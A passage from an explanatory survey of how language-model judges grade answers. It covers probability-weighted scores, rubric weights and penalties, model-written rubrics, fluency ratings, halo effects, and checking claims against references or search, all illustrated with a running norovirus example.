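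The formula assumes that the probabilities of the grades add up to 1, but a model may also give some probability to other text, such as "The". *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (Huynh, Shelby and colleagues, 2026) corrects for this by dividing each grade's probability by the total for all valid grades. If a model puts 0.54 on a 3, 0.36 on a 4 and 0.10 on other text, the uncorrected sum is 3.06 and the corrected score is 3.4.

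Some models' probabilities are not available to users. GPT-4's were not when Liu and colleagues tested it, so they had it grade each text 20 times and estimated the probability of each grade from the share of replies that gave it. This costs more and adds noise. For answer A in the table, a score based on 20 replies would typically be off by about 0.12.

Weighting by probability helped GPT-4 only slightly. On SummEval, the set of expert-graded summaries, it raised GPT-4's average rank correlation with the experts from 0.502 to 0.514, and the older GPT-3.5's from 0.346 to 0.401. Kendall's tau for GPT-4 fell from 0.446 to 0.418, but Liu and colleagues argue that the many ties in the unweighted scores make that comparison unfair. G-Eval also has the model write its own evaluation steps before grading, and without them GPT-4's average rank correlation was 0.500.

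*Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) averages the possible scores on a scale from 0 to 100, weighting each by the probability the judge gives it. A judge that gives 60% probability to 30 and 40% to 40 therefore produces a score of 34. This weighting can separate answers that would otherwise tie, but it does not correct a judge that is too strict or too lenient with every answer.

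### Weights and penalties

Most rubrics with several criteria combine the verdicts in a weighted sum. Each criterion has a number of points, and criteria that describe errors have negative points:

> score = (points for all criteria met, including negative ones) / (total of the positive points)

Sharma and colleagues weight each criterion from −5 to +5 and award half its points when an answer partly satisfies it. Many systems, including Autorubric, raise any negative total to zero.

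A rubric for the norovirus question could have these invented weights:

- Gives the 48-hour rule: +5
- Recommends soap and water over alcohol gel: +4
- Warns against preparing food for others: +2
- Is easy to read: +1
- Suggests that a wait shorter than 48 hours is enough: −4

The positive points add up to 12. The table compares the weighted score with a stricter rule that passes an answer only if it meets every positive criterion and contains no listed error.

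| Readable answer | Points | Weighted score | Passes every criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours; soap; nothing on food | 4 + 1 − 4 = 1 | 0.08 | No |
| No waiting time; soap; food | 4 + 2 + 1 = 7 | 0.58 | No |
| 48 hours, "or 24 if you feel well"; soap; food | 12 − 4 = 8 | 0.67 | No |
| 48 hours; soap; nothing on food | 5 + 4 + 1 = 10 | 0.83 | No |
| 48 hours; soap; food | 12 | 1.00 | Yes |

The weighted sum ranks the answer that contradicts itself above the one that omits the waiting time, although a reader could follow the wrong half of the contradictory advice. A larger penalty would reverse the order, but other good points could still outweigh the error. The stricter rule prevents that, but it also treats an answer that lacks one useful fact the same as an answer that could spread the infection.

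A compromise is to pass only the answers that meet every vital criterion, then rank those by weighted sum. Sharma and colleagues call a criterion mandatory if it adds or deducts 4 or 5 points, but their formula still sums it with the rest. As they point out, a score of 60% could therefore mean that a report has dangerous gaps or that it merely lacks polish.

The same system can look very different under the two rules. In one of Rao and Callison-Burch's experiments, a small model's answers to 81 prompts had a mean weighted score of 0.756, but only 21 answers (26%) met every criterion. The stricter rule is also more sensitive to the judge's mistakes. If a judge is right about each criterion 95% of the time and its errors are independent, a perfect answer has only a 60% chance of passing all ten criteria in a ten-criterion rubric.

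Large penalties also make a weighted sum sensitive to a single wrong verdict. Gumus's rubric gives 3 points for the correct direction of a treatment's effect and 2 for a correct estimate of its size, but takes off 6 for a citation that the system invented or never retrieved. A program detects those citations from a log of the system's searches, but the judge decides whether to apply a 4-point penalty for citing an irrelevant source. On a rubric worth 12 points, a wrong verdict on that penalty changes the score by 0.33, compared with 0.08 for a criterion worth one point. When Gumus had a second judge regrade the answers, the 4-point penalty accounted for most of the disagreement between the judges and changed the ranking of the systems.

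The weights given to criteria often have little justification. *GAPS* (2025) criticises HealthBench, OpenAI's set of health conversations with criteria written by physicians, because the physicians gave no clear reason for ranking one criterion above another. GAPS instead generates its criteria from clinical guidelines.

Another approach is to infer the weight of each criterion from human grades. Rao and Callison-Burch had teaching assistants' total marks and verdicts on each criterion for 1,240 answers to chemistry exam questions, but not the weights. They calculated the weights that best reproduced the totals. These weights were close to whole numbers and, for three of the four questions, explained at least 98.5% of the variation in marks. This approach works only if people have already graded enough answers both by criterion and overall.

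### Examples, context and complexity

Huynh and colleagues tested how changes to a rubric affect a model's agreement with human graders. They used student essays from three assignments, which trained raters had graded, and models' responses to 50 instructions, which three experts had graded. The human graders always used the original rubrics. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B regraded the texts with several versions of the rubrics, and the researchers used Kendall's tau to measure agreement with the human grades.

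One version of the rubric added background information and three graded essays, one good, one middling and one poor. The table gives the results for an argument-writing assignment. With both rubrics, the judge graded each criterion in a separate call, so the differences come from the added essays and background.

| Criterion | GPT-4o, original | GPT-4o, with additions | Llama, original | Llama, with additions |
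|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideas | 0.47 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Organisation | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| Word choice | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| Sentence fluency | 0.46 | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| Conventions | 0.36 | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.49 |

The additions helped GPT-4o on every criterion but made Llama slightly worse on three. On the other two assignments, both judges improved a little on most criteria. Sharma and colleagues also found that short examples inside the criteria, such as the name of a policy that a good report might cite, raised macro-F1 on yes-or-no judgments by 0.01 to 0.03.

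Giving a language model more graded examples can raise or slightly lower its agreement with human raters. Huynh and colleagues cut the number of examples to three in rubrics for grading essays as a whole. For two assignments, the original rubrics had 10 to 18 examples with explanations of their grades, and GPT-4o agreed less with people after the cut. For the third assignment, whose examples had no explanations, agreement improved slightly. Huynh and colleagues suggest that the explanations may matter more than the examples, but they did not test this separately.

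Dividing an overall judgment into parts did not reliably help either. When GPT-4o graded responses to instructions as a whole, its tau with the experts was 0.54. When it answered a list of yes-or-no questions about each response, tau fell to 0.46 with separate calls and to 0.17 with all the questions in one call, where it tended strongly to answer "yes".

Huynh and colleagues attribute part of the drop to the aggregation rule, which uses the proportion of "yes" answers and so gives trivial and crucial requirements equal weight. The much better result with separate calls suggests that batching caused most of the drop. For essays, separate criteria tended to help on the assignment whose overall rubric combined many difficult decisions, but mostly did not help on the two with simpler rubrics. Their advantage may therefore depend on the rubric's complexity, though three assignments are too few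 to establish this.

Combining criterion scores into an overall score also limits agreement between people. The experts' overall grades for the responses had a tau of only 0.53 with the same experts' proportions of "yes" answers. For essays, Huynh and colleagues used a more cautious rule, counting one essay as better than another only if it scored at least as high on every criterion and higher on at least one. Tau between people's overall grades and this ranking was 0.59 to 0.68, although different people had produced the two sets of grades and the criteria did not fully overlap. A judge could therefore match experts on every criterion and still differ from their overall grades.

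### Cheap judges and expensive ones

An inexpensive judge may be good enough if the rubric specifies enough of how to grade. Lin tested this with 24 questions from Taiwanese national exams. The judges were two inexpensive models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, each run at three levels of reasoning effort, which made six judges. All six first answered the questions. Each then graded every set of answers three times, along with an empty set and a set of official answers. What Lin calls the rubric included the official answer where one existed.

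The choice of judge hardly affected the scores. Differences between answers explained 95.6% of the variation, and differences between judges explained 0.2%. Luna's answers scored up to 0.143 of full marks higher when it used more reasoning effort, but using more reasoning effort for judging changed the scores by at most 0.006. Six judges that cost more, based on GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, gave nearly the same scores as the cheaper ones.

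Lin then removed parts of the rubric for 12 of the questions. He measured reliability with the intraclass correlation, which is the share of variation in scores that comes from the answers rather than the judges.

| What the judges received | Intraclass correlation |
|---|---|
| Official answer, criteria and levels | 0.880 |
| Official answer only | 0.888 |
| Neither | 0.628 |

Removing the criteria made no measurable difference, but removing the official answer as well made the judges more lenient and less consistent. Reasoning effort also began to matter, because the judges had to work out the answer themselves. They could still separate good answers from bad ones on a mathematics question and a civics question that they could solve. On questions they could check only against the official answer, the spread between scores fell to about a third. Despite the paper's title, cheap judges were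 sufficient because they had the official answer, and the detailed criteria added little.

No person graded these answers, so the study measures how much the model judges agree with each other, and they could share the same mistakes. The judges gave the official answers 99% of full marks and the empty answers zero, but this rules out only gross errors.

The result does not carry over well to open questions, which rarely have an official answer. On the essays in Lin's data, the judges scored all six writers within 0.04 of one another, whatever guidance the judges had. The essays may have been equally good, or the judges may have been unable to tell them apart.

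Rao and Callison-Burch's tests, which used criteria but no official answers, give more reason for doubt. With the same rubric on the invented chatbot conversations, Gemini 3 Flash matched 60% of the reference grades, GPT-5.4 nano 51% and Llama 3.1 8B 19%. Llama 3.1 8B is probably much weaker than any model Lin tested, so the missing answers may not be the only cause of its low agreement.

Their comparison of research systems is closer to normal use. The two judges, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5, ranked the systems in the same order. Gemini cost a fifth or a sixth as much as Sonnet but was more lenient, giving OpenAI's system an average of 0.77 compared with Sonnet's 0.62. The judges disagreed on 28% of the criteria about critical analysis, about twice the rate for criteria about depth or listing items.

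That difference suggests how far Lin's result might extend. A judge can check a criterion such as "gives the 48-hour rule" by looking for the rule in the answer, but to check "gives sound advice about returning to work" it has to know what the sound advice is. Gumus's rubrics are mostly specific, because they take the expected conclusions from Cochrane reviews, which are systematic summaries of medical evidence. Two judges from different model families agreed on 94% of verdicts when the systems under test were free to find the review. High agreement was easier to reach because most answers met most of the criteria, and physicians have not yet graded any of the answers. Still, a cheap judge is a safer choice when specialists have written the expected facts into the criteria than when the rubric lists general qualities.

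### Rubrics that models write themselves

Writing specific criteria for every question is slow, so researchers have tried giving that job to language models too. GER-Eval, the framework of Siro and colleagues, has three steps:

1. A model reads a description of the task, sometimes with examples of good and bad output, and proposes criteria, each with a name, a description and a scale.
2. The model writes scoring instructions for each criterion.
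3. The same model or another one applies the criteria to a set of texts.

For example, GPT-4o proposed "Creativity" as a criterion for chatbot responses, defined it as originality on a scale from 1 to 5, and gave one response a 4 for its new narrative elements.

The five models that Siro and colleagues tested usually proposed five to eight criteria per data set. The most common were general qualities such as relevance, coherence and accuracy. How consistently other models applied the criteria depended on the subject. When several models scored chatbot dialogue with criteria written by Llama 3.3, the intraclass correlation was 0.73 to 0.81. For summaries of biomedical papers, it was below 0.2 on every criterion.

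Agreement with people followed the same pattern. The models' scores had a rank correlation with human scores of 0.77 to 0.82 on dialogue, but −0.09 to 0.30 on biomedical summaries. With 50 texts per data set, a correlation below about 0.28 cannot be distinguished from zero. Siro and colleagues think models respond mainly to fluency and surface coherence, which matter less when quality depends on facts and terminology. They also suggest that each model interprets criteria differently.

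The judge models were applying rubrics that people had written, so these weak correlations show that the judges struggled to grade biomedical content even with human criteria. They do not show whether models write worse criteria than people do.

In *RubricRAG*, Dhole (2026) compared grading criteria written by a language model with criteria written by physicians. Dhole gave Qwen3-14B health questions from HealthBench and asked it to write criteria as a physician would, with positive and negative points. A judge then graded the same answers with both sets of criteria. The rank correlation between the two sets of scores was only 0.43.

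One question came from a woman in labour at a rural health post without a surgery unit. The physicians' criteria included specific advice, such as raising the hips if the umbilical cord slips out before the baby. The model's were mostly general, such as recommending transfer to a better-equipped hospital if complications arise.

The model also mistakenly gave negative points to good behaviour. It assigned −5 to "Avoids suggesting any home management of complications without professional care" and made the same mistake in its four other negative criteria. An answer that met all ten criteria would earn 17 points, lose 17 and score zero. If such mistakes were common, they would help explain why the average score was −0.04 with the model's criteria and 0.37 with the physicians'.

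The results improved when Dhole added physicians' rubrics for 20 similar questions to the prompt as examples. The correlation rose to 0.55 and the average score to 0.41. However, the model repeated itself more. It might reward answers that advise a transfer and also penalise those that don't, which in effect doubles the weight of a single fact.

Models can also damage good criteria by rewriting them. Sharma and colleagues had a model expand their human-written criteria with qualifications and examples, without using cases where judges disagreed to guide the changes. With yes-or-no grading, macro-F1 fell from 0.72–0.76 to 0.51–0.56, close to the level of guessing. Sharma and colleagues think the new wording changed the meaning and emphasis of the criteria. The short examples that improved agreement in the same study left the original wording intact.

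## Grading fluency

Grading fluency requires no subject knowledge or reference answer, so it seems like the easiest criterion to give to a language model. But the grades are among the hardest to validate, because current models produce few badly written answers to test them on.

### What the criterion includes

Anand, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs*, wrote an unusually detailed fluency prompt. They had altered several chatbots to remove the polished style that people associate with AI, and wanted to know whether the writing had got worse. Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the texts in pairs, in both orders, and gave each text a score from 1 to 5:

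- **5:** The text reads naturally from start to finish.
- **4:** It has small errors or awkward phrases, but nothing slows the reader down.
- **3:** It is understandable, but the reader has to slow down or reread in places.
- **2:** Frequent problems make reading an effort throughout.
- **1:** It is so broken that it is very hard to read at all.

The scale measures how much the problems interfere with reading, not how many there are. An answer with a few slips that don't interrupt the reader still gets a 4. An essay by one altered chatbot, with phrases such as "we can't be the same like them", received a 2.

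Much of the prompt lists what the judge must ignore, including factual errors, failure to address the question, length, casual tone, whether the text seems human, and an abrupt ending. Dense technical prose can get a 5 if it is grammatical and coherent. Headings and lists don't affect the score, but stray symbols and garbled markup lower it. By these rules the norovirus answer deserves a 5, even though following it would mean returning to work a day too early.

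To check the judge, one of the researchers scored 60 pairs without knowing which model had written which text. In all three comparisons between groups of texts, the researcher and the judge agreed on which group was more fluent, but the judge's scores differed more between groups. The judge scored the ordinary chatbots 1.69 points above the "base" models, which have had no chat training, while the researcher scored them 0.86 points above. Because the only rater was an author of the study, this checks the general direction of the scores and gives little evidence about the scores of single texts.

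Other researchers define fluency differently. Anand and colleagues include the flow from one sentence to the next. In SummEval, the set of expert-graded news summaries, fluency covers only the quality of individual sentences, and the flow between them is a separate criterion called coherence. Two studies that report agreement on "fluency" may therefore have graded different things.

### Why the scores bunch at the top

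In *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization*, Ye, Yang and colleagues (2026) had DeepSeek V4 Flash grade answers from four open chat models for fluency on a scale from 0 to 100. Three of the models averaged 97 to 99. The fourth, which has only half a billion parameters, averaged 90.

Human experts are nearly as generous, even with older text. The 16 systems that produced SummEval's 1,600 summaries make more surface errors than current models do, yet 86% of the summaries had a median expert score of 5 for fluency. A random sample of 100 of these summaries would contain only about 14 with a lower median score, so a validation study would depend almost entirely on those 14.

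*LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (November 2026) shows how poor agreement can be in these conditions. Two open models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5, graded each summary on one criterion per call. Their scores were probability-weighted averages, as in G-Eval, rounded to whole numbers. The table gives Krippendorff's alpha with the median expert score. The judges' figures cover 320 summaries held out for testing, and the other columns cover all 1,600.

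| Criterion | Gemma 3 | Qwen 3.5 | Crowd workers | One expert against the other two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.02 | 0.60 |
| Consistency with the article | 0.64 | 0.53 | −0.35 | 0.75 |
| Fluency | −0.42 | −0.11 | −0.39 | 0.57 |
| Relevance | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.06 | 0.42 |

The two judges and the crowd workers all did worse than chance on fluency. The experts agreed with one another moderately well, so the criterion was not too vague to apply.

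The bunching of expert scores at 4 and 5 cannot by itself explain the negative figures for fluency, because the experts' consistency scores were bunched about as much. Of the 1,280 summaries outside the test set, experts gave 1,160 a 4 or 5 for fluency and 1,155 a 4 or 5 for consistency. The judges agreed with the experts fairly well on consistency because they also gave high scores for it, but they gave much lower scores for fluency.

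A judge can get a negative alpha without preferring bad writing if it is much stricter than the experts. Suppose experts give every text a 5 and a judge gives every text a 3. The two scores for a text always differ, while two scores drawn at random from the whole pool differ about half the time. Alpha is then about 1 − 1/0.5, or −1, even though the judge put no pair of texts in the wrong order. In the real data, both judges were far too strict, but their rankings of the summaries agreed weakly with the experts', with a tau of 0.30 for Qwen 3.5 and 0.25 for Gemma 3.

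### Lower-case text and a literal rubric

The strictness most likely comes from a mismatch between the rubric and the texts. SummEval's rubric requires sentences to have "no formatting problems, capitalization errors or obviously ungrammatical sentences". But its summaries are entirely in lower case, often with stray spaces around the punctuation. One of them includes the phrase "his team 's 0-0 draw with burnley ."

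The researchers gave the judges this definition along with descriptions of the five levels. A summary with clear grammatical errors or formatting problems in several sentences gets a 2, so a judge that applied this literally would mark down nearly every summary. The experts worked from the same definition but evidently did not mark down most of the texts for the missing capitals. A flaw that all the summaries share would also lower the scores without changing their order much, which fits the weak but positive tau.

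The researchers say only that their rubric "may contribute", and they did not try another wording or restore the capitals. The crowd workers' result may have a different cause, because their scores also disagreed with the experts' on consistency, where capital letters don't matter.

### What the judge's activations add

Converting the judges' scores to the experts' scale would solve the problem if strictness were its only cause. The researchers tested this by fitting several corrections on the 1,280 other summaries and applying them to the test set.

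| Source of the fluency grade | Gemma 3 | Qwen 3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| The judge's rounded score | −0.42 | −0.11 |
| The judge's unrounded score, translated to the experts' scale | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| A classifier that uses the judge's probabilities for all five grades | 0.38 | 0.39 |
| A classifier that uses the judge's internal activations | 0.56 | 0.60 |

The activations are the numbers inside the network just before it produces a grade. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks them down into features, only a few of which are active at a time. They kept the features that were active disproportionately often on summaries that experts had rated well or badly, which left 42 for Gemma 3 and 60 for Qwen 3.5. They then trained a simple classifier on these features to predict the expert score.

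Most of the improvement came from correcting the scale, which requires only the judge's output and some expert grades. The further gain of about 0.2 suggests that the models contained information about fluency that their scores did not reflect, but it does not show that a judge uses those features when it grades. The classifiers might also have learned to recognise particular summarisation systems, since summaries from every system could appear in both the training and test data. Crude versions of that explanation are less likely, because simple properties of the text, such as sentence length and punctuation, did not predict the experts' fluency scores at all.

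The classifiers' scores of 0.56 and 0.60 are close to the single expert's 0.57, but the comparison favours the classifiers because they were scored against the median of three experts, which is easier to match than the median of two used for the single expert. The classifiers also require access to a model's internals, which companies do not provide for closed models. Most users would do better to collect some expert grades and use them to correct the judge's scale.

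These results are for summaries of news articles, not answers to questions. Chatbots seldom write without capitals, so the negative alphas probably won't recur on their answers. But other features that a judge penalizes and experts don't, such as answering mostly in bullet points, could also produce negative alphas.

### Better agreement on damaged answers

Ye and colleagues' study did use answers, and its fluency scores matched human scores much better. They studied model editing, which changes a single fact in a trained model. In one case they edited a model to place a German railway station in Switzerland, then asked it for the official languages of the station's country. Editing can damage a model's writing, so they also had the judge score fluency from 0 to 5, with low scores for repeated phrases, broken syntax and garbled text.

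Human raters scored 100 of the answers with the same rubric. Their fluency scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.86 with the judge's. The averages were also close, at 4.34 for the judge and 4.39 for the humans, so this judge was not too strict.

The wider range of quality probably explains part of the difference. After editing, average fluency ranged from 91 out of 100 for one version of Mistral-7B to 21 for another, which had almost stopped producing usable language. A few terrible answers can raise a Pearson correlation a great deal. For example, a judge and a human might grade 100 answers and both give a 1 to the 10 that are gibberish. If each gives half of the other 90 a 4 and half a 5, but the judge does so at random, the correlation is still 0.83, although the judge cannot tell a 4 from a 5.

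Rank correlation is a useful check because it depends less on extreme scores. In the imaginary case it would be only 0.33. In Ye and colleagues' data it was 0.75, lower than the Pearson figure but far above 0.33, so the judge probably did more than identify the very disfluent answers.

The two studies differ in more than the range of quality. Alpha counts differences in strictness as disagreement and a correlation does not, so 0.86 and −0.42 are not directly comparable. Ye and colleagues' rubric does not mention capital letters, either. Separating these explanations would take a study that varies the range of quality while keeping the judge, the rubric and the statistic fixed, and nobody has done one. Meanwhile, anyone validating a fluency judge for ordinary answers should add some badly written ones to the sample, but report agreement on the ordinary ones separately.

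### When one grade affects another

A fluency grade can also be wrong because it reflects some other quality. A grader who spots the 24-hour error in the norovirus answer may also mark down its style. More dangerously, a grader may give the answer a higher accuracy grade because it reads smoothly. Psychologists call this the halo effect, and research on it in human raters goes back at least to Thorndike in 1920.

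A correlation between two scores doesn't prove that one influenced the other, because good qualities often occur together. In the 2003 TREC pilot, assessors' scores for organization tended to follow their scores for content. The assessors' opinion of the content may have affected how they scored organization, or people who knew the subject might have organized their replies better.

An experiment can tell the two apart by changing one quality and leaving the rest alone. Correcting "24 hours" to "48 hours" in the norovirus answer should raise its accuracy grade without changing its fluency grade. Adding grammatical mistakes should lower its fluency grade without changing its accuracy grade. Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?*, used 18 kinds of targeted change like these and found that language-model judges did confuse criteria. They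 had first written clear definitions of 11 common qualities to rule out vague wording as the cause. Telling a judge to ignore the truth when it grades fluency may therefore not stop accuracy from affecting the grade.

Ye and colleagues' study offers only weak evidence that a judge can grade fluency separately from factuality. Their judge graded both in the same reply, and unedited models scored below 10 out of 100 for factuality but mostly above 97 for fluency. However, "factuality" meant using the planted fact, which was false in the real world. The unedited models scored low on it for giving ordinary answers, which a judge would have had little reason to dislike.

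### An audit of twelve essay judges

When researchers cannot alter the texts, they can estimate spillover statistically. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, August 2026) did this in a preregistered audit, whose hypotheses and analysis rules were fixed before the data came in. Twelve LLM judges from four companies scored 977 practice essays for ENEM, the Brazilian national secondary-school exam, on five criteria worth 200 points each.

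The method has three steps:

1. A statistical model estimates how good each essay is overall, how strict each judge is and how hard each criterion is.
2. From these it predicts every score, and subtracts the prediction from the score the judge actually gave.
3. The halo measure is the average correlation between the remainders on different criteria.

If the model predicts 120 points for an essay on all five criteria and a judge gives it 160 on all five, the remainders are all +40. If the same judge's remainders on other essays also tend to be all positive or all negative, a general impression is probably driving the scores. Subtracting the prediction removes the correlation due to good writers tending to do well on everything. Before that correction, the correlations between a judge's scores on different criteria ranged from 0.48 to 0.79. Afterwards, they averaged 0.26 and ranged from 0.15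 to 0.49.

The comparison was with trained human raters, but they had graded different essays, in English, on different criteria. Their average was 0.15. Under the preregistered rule, the judges had to exceed the humans by more than 0.10, and they passed that threshold by only 0.016.

Sunkavalli then had 11 of the judges grade the same English essays as the humans, on the same criteria, and the result reversed.

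| English essay set | Two human raters, modelled alone | Two human raters, modelled with the judges | Judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set 7 | 0.00–0.07 | 0.36 and 0.47 | 0.07–0.36, median 0.19 |
| Set 8 | 0.26 | 0.53 and 0.59 | 0.27–0.58, median 0.37 |

No judge now showed more halo than the more affected human, and most showed less than either human. But the humans' halo figures rose sharply between the two analyses, although their scores had not changed. This is probably because the estimate of each essay's quality came from 11 judges and only two humans, so the judges dominated it. When both humans liked an essay more than the judges did, their remainders were positive on every criterion, which looks like halo even if it is only a difference of opinion.

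Sunkavalli therefore treats the comparison with humans as unresolved and does not claim the opposite result. The check was not preregistered and might not have been run if the first comparison had come out the other way. The audit does establish that halo figures from different studies, or even from different analyses of the same scores, cannot be compared directly.

### One call or several

The usual remedy is to grade each criterion in a separate call, so that the judge has not just graded another one. Sunkavalli tested this with six inexpensive judges on 125 of the Brazilian essays. The median halo measure fell from 0.31 to 0.16, and five of the six judges improved. This test was also exploratory, but the drop is large. Separate calls also did much better in Huynh and colleagues' test of yes-or-no questions.

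Less halo does not necessarily mean more accurate grades, and Sunkavalli did not report whether the separate scores were closer to human ones. They might even be further away, because the human reference scores for the Brazilian essays also showed halo, with a measure of 0.48, higher than for all but one of the judges.

In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) offer some evidence that it often matters little whether a model grades one criterion at a time or the whole rubric at once. Three inexpensive language models graded 5,003 combinations of text and criterion both ways. The texts included student essays, chemistry answers and chatbot replies. The study mainly compared these judges with cheaper classifiers, and its conclusions were the same either way. Grading each criterion separately cost about 1.6 to 2.4 times as much, which is less than the number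 of criteria would suggest but adds up over thousands of answers.

Separate calls also don't guarantee that a judge will distinguish between criteria as experts do. The study of 1,600 summaries used a separate call for each criterion. Gemma 3's fluency and coherence scores still agreed with an alpha of 0.53, compared with −0.17 for the experts' scores. Some of that gap may come from Gemma's strictness on fluency. But Gemma read the same summary in each call, so the same overall assessment could have influenced both scores.

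The case for a separate call is strongest when one grade must not influence another, as with fluency and accuracy. It is weaker for a list of key facts, where each check has a definite answer. A separate fluency call can also leave out material that the judge doesn't need. The researchers who graded the summaries left the news article out of the fluency prompt, so the judge could check facts only against what it had learned in training.

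## Grading factual accuracy

A judge can grade fluency from the answer alone, but to grade accuracy it needs facts to compare the answer with. Those facts can come from a reference answer, documents or search results, or what the judge learned in training. Each source has its own grading procedure, and the norovirus answer can get a different grade from each.

### Comparing the answer with a reference

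In the simplest procedure, the judge receives the question, the answer and a reference answer, and decides whether the two answers match. *Cortex* (2026), a study of how to store new information in a model's parameters, includes a typical prompt, under which an answer is correct if it has all the important information in the reference and nothing that contradicts it. If the reference names Barack Obama's children as Malia and Sasha, "sasha and malia obama" passes, while "Malia" and "Malia, Sasha, and Susan" fail.

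If the reference for the norovirus question consists of the three key facts, the answer is incorrect because it gives 24 hours instead of 48. An answer that gave the right waiting time and only left out the warning about food would also be incorrect, because this prompt has no grade between correct and incorrect. *Long-Context Long-Form Question Answering for Legal Domain* (2026) uses three grades: incorrect if a claim is wrong, partial if a necessary claim is missing, and complete if every necessary claim is present. The norovirus answer meets the definitions of both incorrect and partial, so the rubric also needs a rule for which grade takes priority.

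*LEXam* (2025), a benchmark built from law exams, instructs the judge in its grading prompt to generally penalise additions to the reference unless it is certain that they are correct and relevant. The norovirus answer's statement about recovery time is an addition of this kind. The judge must use its own knowledge to be certain, so even this procedure does not rely entirely on the reference.

Comparing an answer with a reference works well when the answer is short and the reference is sound. In *Adapt or Calibrate?* (2026), GPT-5 mini graded 200 free-form answers to questions about medical images. Its grades matched those of one author, who was not a medical expert, on 96.5% of the answers, with a kappa of 0.93. Agreement can be much lower on long answers, as it was for factual consistency in the public health study *Healthier LLMs*.

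### Splitting the answer into claims

A long answer often mixes true and false statements, sometimes within one sentence. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, therefore grade it in smaller pieces:

1. Split the answer into claims that each contain one piece of information.
2. Check each claim against a chosen source, such as Wikipedia.
3. Calculate the share of claims that the source supports.

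> FActScore = (claims the source supports) / (all claims in the answer)

A system's score is the average score of its answers, excluding questions it declines to answer. With the UKHSA's guidance as the source, the norovirus answer scores as follows.

| Claim | Supported? |
|---|---|
| People can return 24 hours after symptoms stop | No |
| Hands need washing with soap and water | Yes |
| Alcohol gel does not kill the virus | Yes |
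| Most people recover within two or three days | Yes |

The answer scores 3/4, or 75%, whereas it failed when compared with the reference. Every claim has the same weight, so the wrong waiting time lowers the score no more than a wrong recovery time would. The score also depends on the choice of source. Min and colleagues accept this and define accuracy relative to a source that readers trust, since sources can conflict.

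To test the method, human annotators checked biographies of 183 people against Wikipedia, at a cost of about $4 per biography. InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3% and PerplexityAI, which could search the web, 71.5%. An automated version estimated each system's overall score with an error of less than 2%, but this doesn't measure its accuracy on single claims.

Later systems search more widely. The Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator (SAFE, 2024) looks up each claim on the web and judges it from the results, according to *ElementCheck* (2026). SAFE also rewrites vague references, such as "the virus", and drops irrelevant claims. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the developers of a later tool, VeriScore, objected that dropping these claims also removes many worth checking. VeriScore instead extracts only claims that a search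 could verify.

Searching separately for every claim is slow and repetitive. *EAVer* (2026) groups related claims, reuses evidence and searches only when the model is not confident enough to decide directly. This reduces the number of searches, but the model may never check a claim it has confidently misjudged.

Splitting an answer into claims seems to be the most reliable step. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026) reports that two of its authors checked 410 claims a model had extracted from 15 answers. Only one claim misstated the answer, 13 made no sense without their context, and the model had missed three claims.

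Checking claims is harder, partly because an unsupported claim is not necessarily false. Min and colleagues examined 30 of PerplexityAI's unsupported claims. For 13 of them, Wikipedia had a sentence that contradicted the claim. Another seven were unsupported mainly because Wikipedia did not mention something it probably would have if it were true. Annotators had mislabeled three, and most of the rest were subjective.

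The amount of evidence can therefore change the score a lot. In *Beyond Precision*, Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026) used the same 183 people but checked claims only against documents retrieved for each question, which yielded about 11 facts per person. GPT-4o mini scored 13.3%, compared with 58.3% for the much older ChatGPT. Newer models are unlikely to have become that much worse at biography, so most of the gap probably comes from how the claims were checked. Across all their data, the evidence left more claims unsettled than it contradicted.

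### Why claim checking needs recall

The share of supported claims measures precision, and the easiest way to improve precision is to write less. The one-sentence answer "Alcohol gel does not kill norovirus" would score 100%, even though it omits when to return to work. Min and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. In their data, claims near the end of a biography were wrong more often, so a system could raise its score by stopping early. It could also raise its score by refusing difficult questions. ChatGPT declined 14.2% of the requests, and counting each refusal as zero would lower its score from 58.3% to 50.0%.

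SAFE's designers addressed this by adding a measure of recall based on a target number of claims, K:

> recall at K = (supported claims) / K, up to a maximum of 1

F1@K combines precision and recall as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). The table uses an invented target of six claims. The padded answer adds that norovirus causes vomiting, causes diarrhoea and spreads easily.

| Answer | Precision | Recall at 6 | F1@6 |
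|---|---|---|---|
| One sentence about alcohol gel | 1.00 | 0.17 | 0.29 |
| The norovirus answer | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| The norovirus answer, padded | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.92 |

The very short answer no longer scores highest, but padding now raises the score. The third answer still advises returning to work a day early, and it scores 0.92 because any true statement counts towards the target. Amatya and colleagues found the same problem in real scores. When they removed claims irrelevant to the question, precision fell by 4 to 15 points for every training method that produced long answers. The choice of evidence, recall target and judge each changed the results more than any of the five training methods they compared.

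The target number of claims is also somewhat arbitrary. Jafari and colleagues point out that it usually comes from the number of claims a group of models produces, which may differ from the number a good answer needs. Key-fact recall does not need a target. The norovirus answer supplies one of three key facts, and padding would not raise its recall.

### Letting the judge decide unaided

The third procedure gives the judge only the question and the answer. For example, *VerifyBench* (2025) includes a prompt without a reference that has the judge analyse a mathematics problem and a solution, then reply yes or no. This takes little effort and works for any question, but the judge has to recall or work out the correct answer itself. It will fail the norovirus answer if it recalls the British rule, but may pass it if it recalls Alexandria's.

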